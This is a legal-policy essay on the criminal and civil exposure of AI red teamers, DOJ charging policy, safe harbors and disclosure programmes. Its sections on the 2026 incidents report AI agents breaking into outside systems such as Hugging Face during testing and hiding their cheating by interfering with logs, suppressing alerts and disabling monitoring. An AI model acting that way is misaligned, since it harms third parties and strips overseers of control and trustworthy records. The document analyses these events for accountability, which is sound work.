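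No US federal exemption covers testing whether an AI model can generate child sexual abuse material. Arkansas has an exemption, but it gives no protection from federal law, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. According to Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reporting hotlines may hold this material but not generate it, and only law enforcement may do both. Developers therefore test harmless substitutes or avoid such testing. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn told Tech Policy Press that red teamers are working "with one hand tied behind their backs" and called for a narrow federal safe harbor. The UK has passed a law letting approved organizations test models for this ability, but Mai and colleagues report that the scheme is not yet operating.

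England and Wales criminalize creating or sharing intimate images of adults without their consent, while US federal law covers distribution but not creation. An adult volunteer can consent to the use of their photograph in a test, but nobody can give valid consent for a child.

British terrorism law is more lenient toward researchers. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, to collect or record information likely to be useful to a terrorist. The offence could cover a researcher in case 1 who saves a model's bomb instructions, but the Act expressly recognizes academic research as a reasonable excuse. A company's red team would have to argue that its work also qualifies, which it can do because the Act's list of excuses is not exhaustive.

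### Cases 2 and 5

In case 2, the researcher's liability under UK law depends heavily on what they do after the stranger's address appears. If they report the flaw and delete the address, they have a good answer to a section 170 charge, but if they run the prompt 50 more times to measure the problem, they don't, unless one of the defences applies. A screenshot with the name and address blacked out normally proves the flaw as well as an unredacted one.

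If the shop had hired the researcher, there would be little question of hacking, but UK law would normally require a written contract governing how the researcher handles customers' data. Interception law has little relevance to an address in a database, but it could matter, especially in Britain, if the assistant revealed messages the stranger had earlier sent to the shop.

The team in case 5 probably does not commit fraud if its links only count clicks, because it has no plan to take money or property. However, a court would look at the whole design and not just the team's account of its motives. In Britain, the team would also need to justify using the workers' names and job details, which is difficult when neither the workers nor their employer knows about the test.

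Asking for passwords greatly increases the legal risk. A company login might count as confidential business information under *Carpenter*. Posing as a real bank could violate California's anti-phishing law, even if the employer agreed to the test and the team deleted every password.

The team could recruit volunteers, as Heiding and colleagues did, or work through an employer's training programme. Either way, it should use an invented company as the supposed sender of the messages. To measure how many people would give up a password, the team can have the page record that someone typed in the box without transmitting or storing the text.

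## How individual researchers and institutions are treated

The CFAA applies to any "person", which it defines to include companies, universities and government bodies. It exempts the lawfully authorized work of police and intelligence agencies but makes no exception for academic or corporate research. A student and a large AI company therefore commit the same offence if they do the same thing with the same intent. Their practical risks differ with who has given them permission, who pays for their defence and how prosecutors use their discretion.

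### Five kinds of tester

The table shows the usual position in the United States, though contracts and state laws vary.

| Tester | Source of authorization | Who pays for lawyers | Insurance or indemnity | What a prosecutor would weigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffiliated individual | A bug bounty or disclosure policy that covers the test; otherwise an ordinary account | The researcher, or a charity or volunteer lawyer | Usually none, and professional policies normally exclude deliberate crimes | Messages that reveal motive, the amount of data taken, and whether the researcher told the owner |
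| University researcher | The same as for an individual when the system belongs to someone else | The university, for staff doing their jobs; students may need a law school clinic | The university's liability cover, which may not include students' own projects | Whether the project had an approved plan and followed it |
| Contracted evaluator | The client's written permission, for systems the client controls | The evaluator's firm, or the client if the contract requires it | Professional liability insurance and any promise by the client to cover claims | Whether the test stayed within its agreed scope, and whether the client had the right to consent |
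| Developer's own staff | The employer, for its own models and machines | Usually the employer | The employer's duty to cover work-related losses; extra insurance for directors and officers | What each person knew, plus the company's record, safeguards and cooperation |
| Government institute | An agreement with the developer, or a power in legislation | The government, in most civil suits over official work | The government normally bears the cost itself | Whether staff had legal power to run the test and stayed within it |

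Defending a federal criminal case can cost an individual researcher hundreds of thousands of dollars. The EFF advises some researchers for free, and the Security Research Legal Defense Fund, set up in 2023, helps pay for lawyers in some good-faith cases. Permission to test is scarce. Stanford HAI found that none of seven leading AI developers gave outside testers comprehensive protection. HackerOne has tried to change this with a voluntary framework for good-faith AI research (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*), but it can provide permission only from the companies that adopt it.

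A university can pay for a lawyer but cannot authorize its researchers to enter someone else's computer. Its own lawyers represent the university, which may prefer to stop a project rather than defend it. When MIT researchers studied the mobile voting app Voatz in 2020, they got help from a Boston University law clinic and built their own imitation of the company's server. They ran their tests only on the imitation, so they did not need the company's permission to use the real server.

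Contracted evaluators have the clearest permission, but it may come from someone who has no right to give it. In September 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired the security firm Coalfire to test several courthouses. Two of its employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered one at night, set off the alarm and showed deputies their authorization letter. The sheriff had them arrested anyway because the building belonged to the county, not the state. Prosecutors charged them with burglary, reduced the charge to trespass and dropped it in January 2020. The county paid $600,000 in 2026 to settle their lawsuit. An AI evaluator has the same problem if a client approves an attack on a system that a cloud provider or supplier controls.

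A developer's staff can attack their employer's models without worrying about consent. California law also requires employers to cover losses that employees incur by following instructions, unless the employees believed the instructions were unlawful. But the company's lawyers represent the company, and its interests can conflict with those of an engineer whose legal bills it is paying, because the Justice Department gives companies credit for identifying the individuals responsible for a crime. An engineer whom investigators want to interview about an escaped agent may therefore need a separate lawyer.

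Government testers have limited legal protection. The CFAA's exception for law enforcement and intelligence agencies doesn't cover the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, so the center depends on developers' consent. If someone sues a federal employee for negligence at work, the government normally takes the employee's place as defendant. That rule doesn't apply to claims under federal statutes that allow suits against individuals, so someone could still sue the employee under the CFAA.

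### People who said they were doing research

Andrew Auernheimer and Daniel Spitler collected iPad owners' email addresses from AT&T's website, and Auernheimer gave the list to the news site Gawker. Prosecutors used chat logs in which the two men discussed profiting from a fall in AT&T's share price. They also turned what might have been a misdemeanour into a felony by arguing that the access furthered a violation of New Jersey's hacking law. Spitler pleaded guilty and got probation, while Auernheimer went to trial and served about a year in prison before his appeal succeeded.

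Aaron Swartz's affiliation with Harvard did not protect him from prosecution. His research fellowship there gave him access to JSTOR, but he used MIT's network to download more than four million articles, with a laptop hidden in a wiring cupboard. Supporters pointed to his earlier research on large collections of articles, while prosecutors said he planned to distribute the files. JSTOR settled with him and said it did not want a prosecution, and MIT stayed neutral. Prosecutors eventually brought 13 felony charges with a combined maximum of decades in prison, though they offered a plea deal of about six months. Swartz killed himself in January 2013 while awaiting trial, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

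In a more recent case, Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, wrote a tool that searched Amazon's cloud for badly configured accounts, then used it to copy data from more than 30 organizations, including the bank Capital One. The Capital One data alone covered over 100 million people. Thompson never reported the flaw to the bank, and she used some victims' servers to mine cryptocurrency for herself. At trial in 2022, her lawyers presented her as an inexperienced security researcher, but a jury convicted her of wire fraud and several CFAA offences. The judge sentenced her to time served and probation, a sentence that an appeals court rejected in 2025 as too lenient.

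In October 2021 Josh Renaud, a journalist at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, noticed that a Missouri government website included teachers' Social Security numbers in the source code it sent to every visitor's browser. The newspaper told the state and held the story until officials had removed the page. Governor Mike Parson called Renaud's actions hacking and asked for a prosecution. Police investigated both Renaud and Shaji Khan, a university cybersecurity professor who had helped confirm the flaw. The county prosecutor declined to bring charges in February 2022.

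None of these people was testing AI, and the cases are too few and too unusual to show how often prosecutors charge researchers. They do suggest what makes a charge more likely. Auernheimer, Swartz and Thompson all copied far more than they needed to prove a point, and investigators found evidence that two of them had other motives. Neither was true of Renaud and Khan, who did nothing wrong but still spent four months under threat of prosecution for reading a web page.

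Companies can also threaten researchers. In 2020 Facebook ordered New York University researchers to stop using a browser extension that let volunteers share the political ads they saw. Facebook never sued, but it disabled the researchers' accounts the following year, which disrupted their research.

### Companies whose agents broke in

Meta and Google have joined OpenAI and Anthropic in disclosing that their models hacked outsiders during testing, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). None of the four companies had faced criminal charges over these incidents by early December 2026. The FBI had not announced an investigation when ABC News published its report in September. At a congressional hearing that month, FBI Director Kash Patel suggested that the bureau would focus on people who create models to commit crimes. Attorney General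 Todd Blanche said more broadly that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violated criminal law.

Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. That decision alone cannot explain why OpenAI has avoided charges, because prosecutors pursued Swartz even though JSTOR had not wanted him prosecuted. The more likely explanation is that Swartz chose to connect his laptop to MIT's network and download JSTOR's articles, whereas no one at OpenAI is known to have chosen Hugging Face as a target.

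A company that deliberately hacks someone can face charges. Ticketmaster employees repeatedly entered a rival's computers to collect business information, using passwords known to a former employee of the rival. In December 2020 Ticketmaster agreed to pay a $10 million fine. Prosecutors filed criminal charges but postponed them for three years under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a defendant avoid conviction by meeting agreed conditions. A former Ticketmaster executive pleaded guilty. Individuals sometimes get similar agreements, but the case suggests that a company can stay in business after an intrusion case that would end a researcher's career.

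### Ohm's substitution of "employee" for "AI agent"

Paul Ohm argued at a Senate hearing on 30 September that ordinary ideas of guilt fit the 2026 break-ins surprisingly well. He invited senators to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on them. Johnson quotes him as saying the result "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

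The argument assumes that the acts in those reports would have been crimes if people had committed them. It also assumes that a company is responsible for crimes its employees commit while doing their jobs, and that an agent working on a company's test is enough like an employee for the same rule to apply.

The acts look criminal. Chris Painter, METR's president, told the hearing that the agents had spent days trying to hide how they had cheated, including by interfering with logs (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). If a human employee had concealed their actions this way, a jury would treat it as strong evidence that the person knew the conduct was wrong. The rule about companies and their employees is also well established in federal courts.

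The comparison between agents and employees is much weaker. A jury can convict an employee, and the company is guilty because the employee is. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* argues that intent must belong to a defendant. Treating the model as the one with intent would effectively make it a legal person, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break out or go near Hugging Face. The comparison has a similar problem in civil law. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that employers are liable for an employee's wrong only if the employee has legally committed one.

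Ohm's substitution also adds something that did not happen, because readers will assume that an employee who attacked Hugging Face had decided to commit a crime and that a manager could have asked about it. Calling the agents a "faulty web crawler" would make the reports read like an accident investigation, but the passages in which agents recognize that they are exceeding their task would then make little sense. Neither replacement fits well enough to decide whether OpenAI committed a crime.

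Ohm's supporters can answer that people chose the test conditions, even though nobody chose the target. The California Attorney General's complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and blames OpenAI's decisions about how to run the test. Similarly, Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told ABC News that the owner of a tiger in an unlocked cage may not intend an attack but is responsible for the missing lock.

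Nelson's comparison is a good answer to anyone who says the break-in was nobody's fault, but it does not prove the intentional access that the CFAA requires. It fits civil law better. Under traditional rules, a tiger's owner must pay for the injuries it causes even if the cage had an excellent lock, because keeping a tiger is dangerous in itself. Courts have not extended that rule to AI agents, but it is the kind of liability Ohm wants.

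Ohm's argument therefore works better as a criticism of the statute than as grounds for an indictment. He proposed strict liability when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. That would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in unless a court classed the platform as critical infrastructure. His suggestion to amend the CFAA fits the incident better. It would let people sue developers and deployers for losses from an agent's cyberattack, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

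### Whether the law favours institutions

Pixel Envy's *Who Is Legally to Blame for Autonomous A.I. Hacks?* objects to the idea that obviously illegal acts become "a grey area" when a highly valued AI company is responsible. The objection is understandable, but the intent requirement that makes these cases difficult also protects people without money.

Suppose a hobbyist runs an open AI model at home, in a test environment that seems to be offline, and the model breaks into a shop's server. Under the CFAA, the hobbyist has the same defence as Anthropic, that nobody intended the access. Just Security notes that the unpredictability of generative AI arguably shields developers when the law requires knowing or wilful conduct. But a hobbyist would have a harder time getting investigators to believe this defence. Investigators would trace the attack to a home address and might seize every computer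 there before hearing the explanation. OpenAI could publish a technical report and let outsiders read its transcripts, while a hobbyist might have only a few incomplete logs to support an explanation that a guilty person would also give.

Institutions that own AI systems have a further advantage because hacking law depends on the owner's consent. A developer can authorize its staff to jailbreak its chatbot, while an outsider who sends the same prompts may breach the terms of service. The law therefore favours owners even when it treats everyone equally. This advantage comes from ownership more than from being an institution, so a small company has it when testing its own product, but a rich university doesn't when testing someone else's.

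Prosecutors' discretion favours companies more directly. The Justice Department tells prosecutors deciding whether to charge a company to consider how a conviction would affect innocent employees, shareholders and pensioners, and whether the company has a good compliance programme and has fixed the problem. Prosecutors can weigh an individual's circumstances too, but few individuals can point to thousands of jobs at risk or hire a law firm to run an internal investigation. Such policies may be sensible, since a conviction can punish people who knew nothing about the crime, but they give large companies more to bargain with.

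Institutional status gave less protection when prosecutors believed the conduct was deliberate. Swartz was prosecuted despite his Harvard fellowship, and Ticketmaster faced a criminal case despite its size. The evidence suggests that institutions get better treatment in practice, mainly because they can explain themselves and pay for lawyers. It does not support the idea that they escaped charges in 2026 because the statute exempts them or because prosecutors overlooked a clear crime.

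### Where institutions are more exposed

Some public authorities have powers over companies that they would rarely use against a single researcher. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving a hacking offence. In late August 2026, Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall subpoenaed OpenAI over the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. MLex (2026) reports that some observers doubt whether consumer protection law fits internal tests of models that are not on sale. Still, a subpoena can force OpenAI to hand over records before anyone settles that question.

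American companies also lack the Fifth Amendment privilege that lets a person refuse to answer questions or, in some circumstances, to hand over documents if doing so would be incriminating. In its dispute with California over the details of other incidents, which Smalley (2026) describes in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, OpenAI can object that a request is too broad or covers confidential legal advice, but not that the answers might incriminate it.

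Information published voluntarily can also be used against its publisher. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) notes that the state's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI cites its detailed technical reports as evidence of transparency, but the state is using some of that material against it. A lone researcher who publishes a careless blog post runs the same kind of risk, but has far fewer records for investigators to examine.

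Congress can add political pressure even when no one is charged. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September and called its leaders' decisions "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to the hearing where Ohm spoke. Congress cannot convict anyone, but it can subpoena documents and testimony, and its investigations can produce evidence that prosecutors and civil claimants later use.

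California, New York and Illinois require developers of advanced models, but not individual testers, to report "critical safety incidents". *Media Monitor* describes these as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or that involve deception by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk. California generally gives developers 15 days to report and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

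The Hugging Face break-in fell far below the thresholds for injury and damage. The rule on deception might apply because the agents tried to hide their conduct, but the state would have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. *MIT Technology Review* concluded that OpenAI was probably not legally required to disclose the incidents. OpenAI said nothing publicly about its agents' use of a German wiki and the software repository RubyGems until outside researchers found out.

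Data breach laws fill little of this gap. They normally require the organization that held the personal data to notify the people affected, so the duty would fall on the organization an AI agent broke into, not the company that ran the agent. The organization may not know about the break-in. Cohen and colleagues report that two of the three organizations that Anthropic's models entered had not detected the activity before Anthropic contacted them.

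## Promises not to prosecute or sue

Prosecutors can promise in advance not to charge researchers, and companies can promise not to sue them. Such a promise does not change the hacking statutes, so its value depends on who made it and what conditions the researcher has to meet.

### The Justice Department's charging policy

In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time that they should not charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The instruction is in *9-48.000*, the CFAA section of the department's manual for prosecutors. That section is still dated May 2022.

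Less famous parts of the section may matter more to people who test chatbots. They limit the theories of unauthorized access that prosecutors can use against anyone, researcher or not. Prosecutors can charge someone with exceeding authorized access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas, such as files or user accounts, and the person entered a forbidden area knowing the facts that made it forbidden. Breaking the terms of a web service that anyone can join is not enough. Under the section, for example, prosecutors should not charge someone for creating fictional accounts on hiring websites, as the *Sandvig* researchers planned to do. The department has thus adopted, as a matter of discretion, most of the barrier-based reading that the Supreme Court left open in *Van Buren*.

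A contract can still make access unauthorized if it bars someone from particular files or accounts in all circumstances. A clear written demand to stay out also ends a person's authorization once they have received and understood it. A researcher who gets a letter like the one Facebook sent to Power Ventures therefore loses much of this protection.

### What counts as good faith

The department took its definition from the Register of Copyrights, who recommended it in 2021 for an exemption to section 1201. The definition is partly circular, because it describes good-faith research as good-faith testing, but it adds conditions that a prosecutor can check.

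The person must access the computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. A strict reading would exclude anyone who also hoped for a bounty or a publication, so few professional researchers would qualify. A more sensible test is the purpose of the access itself. Auernheimer would probably fail even that test, given his chat messages about profiting from a fall in AT&T's share price.

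The work must also be "designed to avoid any harm" to individuals or the public. This wording concerns how the work was planned, so an unexpected crash would not necessarily disqualify a tester who had limited the number of requests and first tried the tool on a spare server. A tester who took no precautions has a weaker claim, even if no harm resulted.

Finally, the person must use the results primarily to improve the security or safety of that class of devices or services, or of the people who use them. The word "primarily" allows a researcher to give a conference talk about the work, but not to use it for extortion, which is the department's example of research in bad faith. The definition does not expressly require a report to the owner, but a researcher who tells nobody about a flaw will struggle to show that the work improved anyone's security.

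Prosecutors should decline a case if the available evidence shows that the conduct met this definition and that the defendant intended it to. Researchers therefore benefit from records made before the test, such as a written plan and a limit on how much data they would take, because these are much more persuasive than an explanation written after police get involved.

### What the policy cannot prevent

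Nobody can enforce the Justice Department's CFAA charging policy in court. It ends by stating that it creates no rights, and federal judges routinely reject the argument that charges should be dismissed because prosecutors ignored the department's manual. The main safeguard is an internal rule that prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the CFAA. If that section recommends against a charge of exceeding authorized access, prosecutors need approval from the Deputy Attorney General's office to go ahead.

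The federal policy does not bind state prosecutors. A county prosecutor decided whether to charge the Missouri journalist who found teachers' Social Security numbers in a web page, and a federal policy would not have applied. The policy also has no effect on companies' civil CFAA claims, as a law firm's note published by Mondaq points out. The firm also questions how much the policy changed the department's handling of cases.

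The policy also covers only CFAA charges. A prosecutor who accepts that a phishing study was good-faith research under the CFAA could still consider a wire fraud charge.

A future Attorney General could withdraw the policy without asking Congress. The usual time limit for federal charges is five years, so research done in 2026 could lead to a prosecution in 2031 under a less generous policy. The constitutional ban on retroactive criminal laws would not clearly help, because the statute would not have changed. A defendant could argue that punishing reliance on an official statement is unfair, but the Justice Department said only that prosecutors should not charge the conduct, not that it was legal.

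### Bias, harmful outputs and the department's view of AI

A flaw in an AI system may have nothing to do with security. If a hiring tool ranks women's applications below men's, nobody could use that flaw to break in, so an audit that uncovers it is hard to describe as testing a "security flaw or vulnerability".

In HackerOne's *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024), the company's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, asked the department to protect good-faith tests for bias, toxic content, misinformation and similar harms. The proposed policy would not have protected extortion or copying large volumes of data.

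The gap is narrower than the letter suggests, because federal prosecutors already have instructions not to charge people merely for breaking a public service's terms. An auditor who sends ordinary prompts from an ordinary account does not need a research exception. The gap matters when a bias test requires data from behind a login, such as the scores a hiring tool gave other applicants, or after the developer has told the auditor to stop.

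A prompt injection that makes an assistant leak passwords is a security flaw on any definition. Jailbreaks are harder to classify, because a developer may regard the safeguard that a jailbreak defeats as part of its security, even if the result is only an offensive joke.

In a 2024 speech, published as *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*, the then head of the department's Criminal Division said that AI red teaming could help protect people against discrimination and bias. Argentieri announced that the department was revising its 2017 advice on vulnerability disclosure programmes to cover AI, and would ask researchers about their fears of prosecution. The department does not appear to have published the revised advice. The speech does not bind prosecutors, and the department has since moved it to an archive of material that may be outdated. In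 January 2026 Cohen was still complaining to Johnson that the 2022 policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), adds some uncertainty because its instruction to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI contains no exception for research. The 2022 policy is useful because it tells prosecutors to decline some cases even when the conduct is illegal. A researcher acting in good faith whose agent enters a system without permission could therefore fall under both instructions. The order does not repeal the policy, and the more specific instruction to decline ought to prevail. But the policy also allows prosecutors to weigh whether a "novel or sophisticated technique" increases the need for deterrence, and using an AI agent might count as one.

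On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which it now calls "Super Intelligence". *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, under the guidance, unplanned AI behaviour does not by itself create criminal liability. Prosecutors may give a company credit for a sensible programme that failed to prevent misconduct. They should not treat an instruction to "follow the law" as proof that a programme works.

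The guidance creates no new duties, but it gives laboratories a reason to keep good logs. Robinson (2026) reports in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that prosecutors will consider whether a company's records reliably show what people decided and what the AI did. Companies may also have to justify arrangements where a model provider stores no prompts or outputs.

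### The public interest in England and Wales

Prosecutors in England and Wales apply the same general test to hacking as to other crimes. Under the Code for Crown Prosecutors, they ask whether the evidence offers a realistic prospect of conviction, and then whether prosecution is in the public interest. The public-interest factors include the seriousness of the offence, the suspect's culpability, the harm to the victim and whether prosecution would be proportionate.

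The Code has no special rule for security research. A good motive may make a suspect less culpable, and careful work usually does less harm, but prosecutors can still decide that a charge is justified. American prosecutors are instructed to decline a case if they find that the researcher meets the department's definition, while British prosecutors normally prosecute unless the factors against outweigh those in favour. Prosecutors charged Daniel Cuthbert over the tsunami appeal's website even though he had done no damage.

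In England and Wales, a company can also bring a private prosecution, although the Director of Public Prosecutions can take the case over and stop it. English courts occasionally hold prosecutors to their published policies. In *R v Adaway* (2004), the Court of Appeal quashed a trader's conviction because a local authority had prosecuted him contrary to its own policy. If British prosecutors adopted a policy on good-faith research with conditions as clear as the American policy's, it might therefore protect people better.

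### The 2024 proposal to AI companies

Even a perfect charging policy would not stop a developer from suing a researcher or closing their account. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. Some had bug bounties and safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorized access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

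Enforcement was also opaque. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason for a penalty, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney seemed to have an appeals process. Longpre and colleagues knew of four companies that had suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly banned an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied films and other works, and replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars.

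In informal conversations, researchers who had gone ahead with AI red teaming said that fear of losing access affected which subjects people chose and how widely they shared results. These conversations cannot show how common the problem was, and they leave out anyone who was too worried to start.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company promises not to threaten or sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. It also declares their work authorized, waives conflicting terms of service and promises to confirm their good faith if someone else sues them. Under a technical safe harbor, the company makes reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, offers an appeal and restores access if it penalized an account by mistake. The technical commitment probably matters more to most people who test chatbots, because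 a developer can close an account in seconds and rarely needs to sue.

In return, researchers would stay within the systems the policy covers and avoid disrupting them. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If a flaw exposed other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete every copy of the data.

### What developers allow now

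After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include academic research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues found the safe harbor's scope ambiguous. In March 2026, OpenAI also began paying for reports of safety problems that are not ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Its programme covers hidden instructions that hijack a user's agent, if the attack works at least half the time. The programme excludes general jailbreaks, though OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes on particular dangers, such as biological weapons, and invites researchers to apply.

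Anthropic's disclosure policy, as Johnson describes it, requires researchers to test solely to find a reportable vulnerability and to do no more than they need to prove it exists. Anthropic supports their right to publish but wants to coordinate the timing. That is reasonable for a software bug, which the company can fix. It is harder to apply to a finding that a model gives worse medical advice to some patients, since there may be no fix to wait for and patients may need the warning immediately.

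IBM (2025) uses the Justice Department's definition but requires researchers to avoid harm to IBM as well as to the public. A company could read that as covering damage to its reputation, which many worthwhile findings will cause.

In 2025 Longpre, Klyman and other researchers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which moved the discussion from protecting researchers to handling what they find. They proposed standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a centre to pass reports to every company affected. They proposed the centre because the same jailbreak often works on several developers' models. One company's safe harbor is not enough for a researcher who wants to confirm this, because each developer has to give permission.

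Governments have encouraged these promises without changing the law. The American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands offer companies model wording in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). A company that uses it promises to treat good-faith research as authorized and not to pursue or recommend legal action. A researcher could still face prosecution under the CFAA or the CMA, as Disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026) points out.

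The guidance was written for ordinary software, and some of its advice fits AI badly. For example, it lists repeated access to a system among the activities that companies might prohibit. But language models give different answers to the same prompt, so a single success proves little, and a researcher has to run an attack many times to show that it meets OpenAI's 50% threshold.

Developers may also face pressure to become stricter. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) found no safe harbor for AI-assisted security research in any of ten state bills on advanced AI. The bills regulate developers, not researchers, but a Michigan bill, for example, would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks that a model conducts or assists. That would give them a reason to block anyone whose prompts look like hacking.

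### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

HackerOne (2026) published its own standard terms rather than continue to wait for the Justice Department. It announced the terms, called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, on 20 January 2026 for companies that use its platform to receive reports from researchers. They are set out in a short document, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*.

| Subject | What the company promises | Main limit |
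|---|---|---|
| Authorization | To treat good-faith AI research as authorized | Covers only AI systems the company owns or controls |
| Reporting | To protect research reported while the programme is active | Work that nobody reports may fall outside |
| Terms of service | To exempt the research from terms that would interfere with it | Applies "on a limited basis" |
| Legal action | Not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical safeguards | Binds only the company |
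| Claims by others | To make known that the research was in good faith | The researcher must ask, and the company must have the information |
| Unclear cases | Nothing, though it tells researchers to ask before a doubtful test | The company does not commit itself to answer |

The definition of good-faith AI research closely follows the Justice Department's, but it drops the word "solely" and covers testing for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so tests for bias and harmful outputs can qualify. It may exclude conduct such as withholding findings until the company pays, taking sensitive data, or copying a model to build a competing product.

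The definition is still too narrow for some bias research. It requires the researcher to use the results primarily to protect the AI system or "those who use such AI system". A biased hiring tool harms applicants, but its user is the employer. A company would look foolish relying on this point against a serious auditor, but the definition would be better if it covered everyone the system affects.

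Read literally, the reporting clause also protects only research that the company has heard about, so it would not cover a researcher who spends a month testing a chatbot and finds nothing to report. In its guidance for programmes, HackerOne argues that protection should apply by default and should not depend on terms accepted when a researcher submits a report. It also opposes letting a company be the sole judge of good faith or withdraw protection retroactively. Those principles answer two of the main criticisms from 2024, but they are in the guidance and not in the statement itself, so a researcher who wants to rely on them would do well to get the company's agreement in writing.

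The statement also contains no express promise to keep an account open. A company that has waived its terms would have trouble citing them to justify a ban, but it might still suspend the account automatically and resolve the matter later.

It is hard to tell how many companies have adopted the framework. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programmes, but each company must opt in to the AI version. Companies that opt in get a badge on their programme page. The launch announcement lists Anthropic and Goldman Sachs among HackerOne's customers but does not identify either as an adopter, so a researcher has to check each page for the badge.

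### What a company can and cannot authorize

A promise not to sue binds only the company that makes it, but a declaration that the research is authorized can also protect against criminal charges, because liability under both the CFAA and the CMA depends on permission. Longpre and colleagues describe company safe harbors as protection against civil liability and not criminal charges. That is true of a bare promise not to sue, but their model wording also declares the research authorized under the CFAA. If the company controls the system, that declaration should defeat a charge that the researcher entered it without permission.

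The wording matters for British researchers because a declaration that mentions only American statutes leaves room for argument about what the company agreed to in Britain. HackerOne's statement avoids this by calling the research "authorized activity" without naming a law. But the consent covers only what it describes. After *Allison*, a tester with permission to probe a chatbot cannot assume that the permission extends to the customer database behind it.

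A company's permission also covers only what the company controls. A developer that rents servers can usually let someone test the software it runs on them, but it cannot authorize an attack on the hosting company's own systems. HackerOne warns researchers that its statement does not bind third parties. OpenAI requires anyone testing connections between its agents and outside tools to obey the terms of the companies that run those tools. A company also cannot waive its customers' privacy rights.

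The promise to speak up for a researcher helps in such disputes but is easy to overestimate. A letter confirming the researcher's good faith may persuade a prosecutor or calm an angry hosting company, but it does not oblige either to drop the matter. Neither HackerOne nor CISA suggests that the company making the promise should pay the researcher's legal bills.

### Shelter for bad actors and control over critics

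Longpre and colleagues argue that protection under a legal safe harbor should depend on what a person did, which a court can examine afterwards. This is a convincing reply to the common objection that criminals will call themselves researchers. Someone who sells stolen data or ignores the disclosure rules has not met the conditions and can still be sued or prosecuted, and the evidence will contradict any claim to protection.

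The reply is less convincing for account suspensions. A developer that sees someone repeatedly asking for help with a nerve agent has to decide, before it knows who they are, whether to suspend them, and a review six weeks later cannot undo the answers already given. Longpre and colleagues recognize this difficulty and suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse through their accounts. A quick appeal after a suspension would probably be enough for ordinary jailbreaks, but advance approval seems justified for the most dangerous subjects, even though it slows research.

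Companies that approve researchers in advance may choose friendly critics. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that knowing someone at OpenAI seemed to help people get into its programmes. OpenAI also selects a network of outside testers and commissions work from them. Johnson reports that some may take part for as little as five to ten hours a year. These testers can do excellent work, but OpenAI decides what they examine.

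Longpre and colleagues would let outsiders make the choice, perhaps through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a federal programme that gives researchers access to computing and AI tools. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues concede that a company could defeat the purpose by accepting only a few partners. A legal safe harbor open to anyone who follows the rules avoids this problem, which is a good reason not to require prior approval for legal protection.

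### The promises in the five cases

Promises help most in case 1. Federal prosecutors should not charge a researcher merely for jailbreaking a public chatbot against its terms, whether the aim was to study security or bias. The developer could still sue the researcher or close their account. If it had adopted HackerOne's terms, it would have promised not to sue, but it could still close the account. In Britain, the same terms would also give the researcher an answer to the argument that they went beyond the developer's consent.

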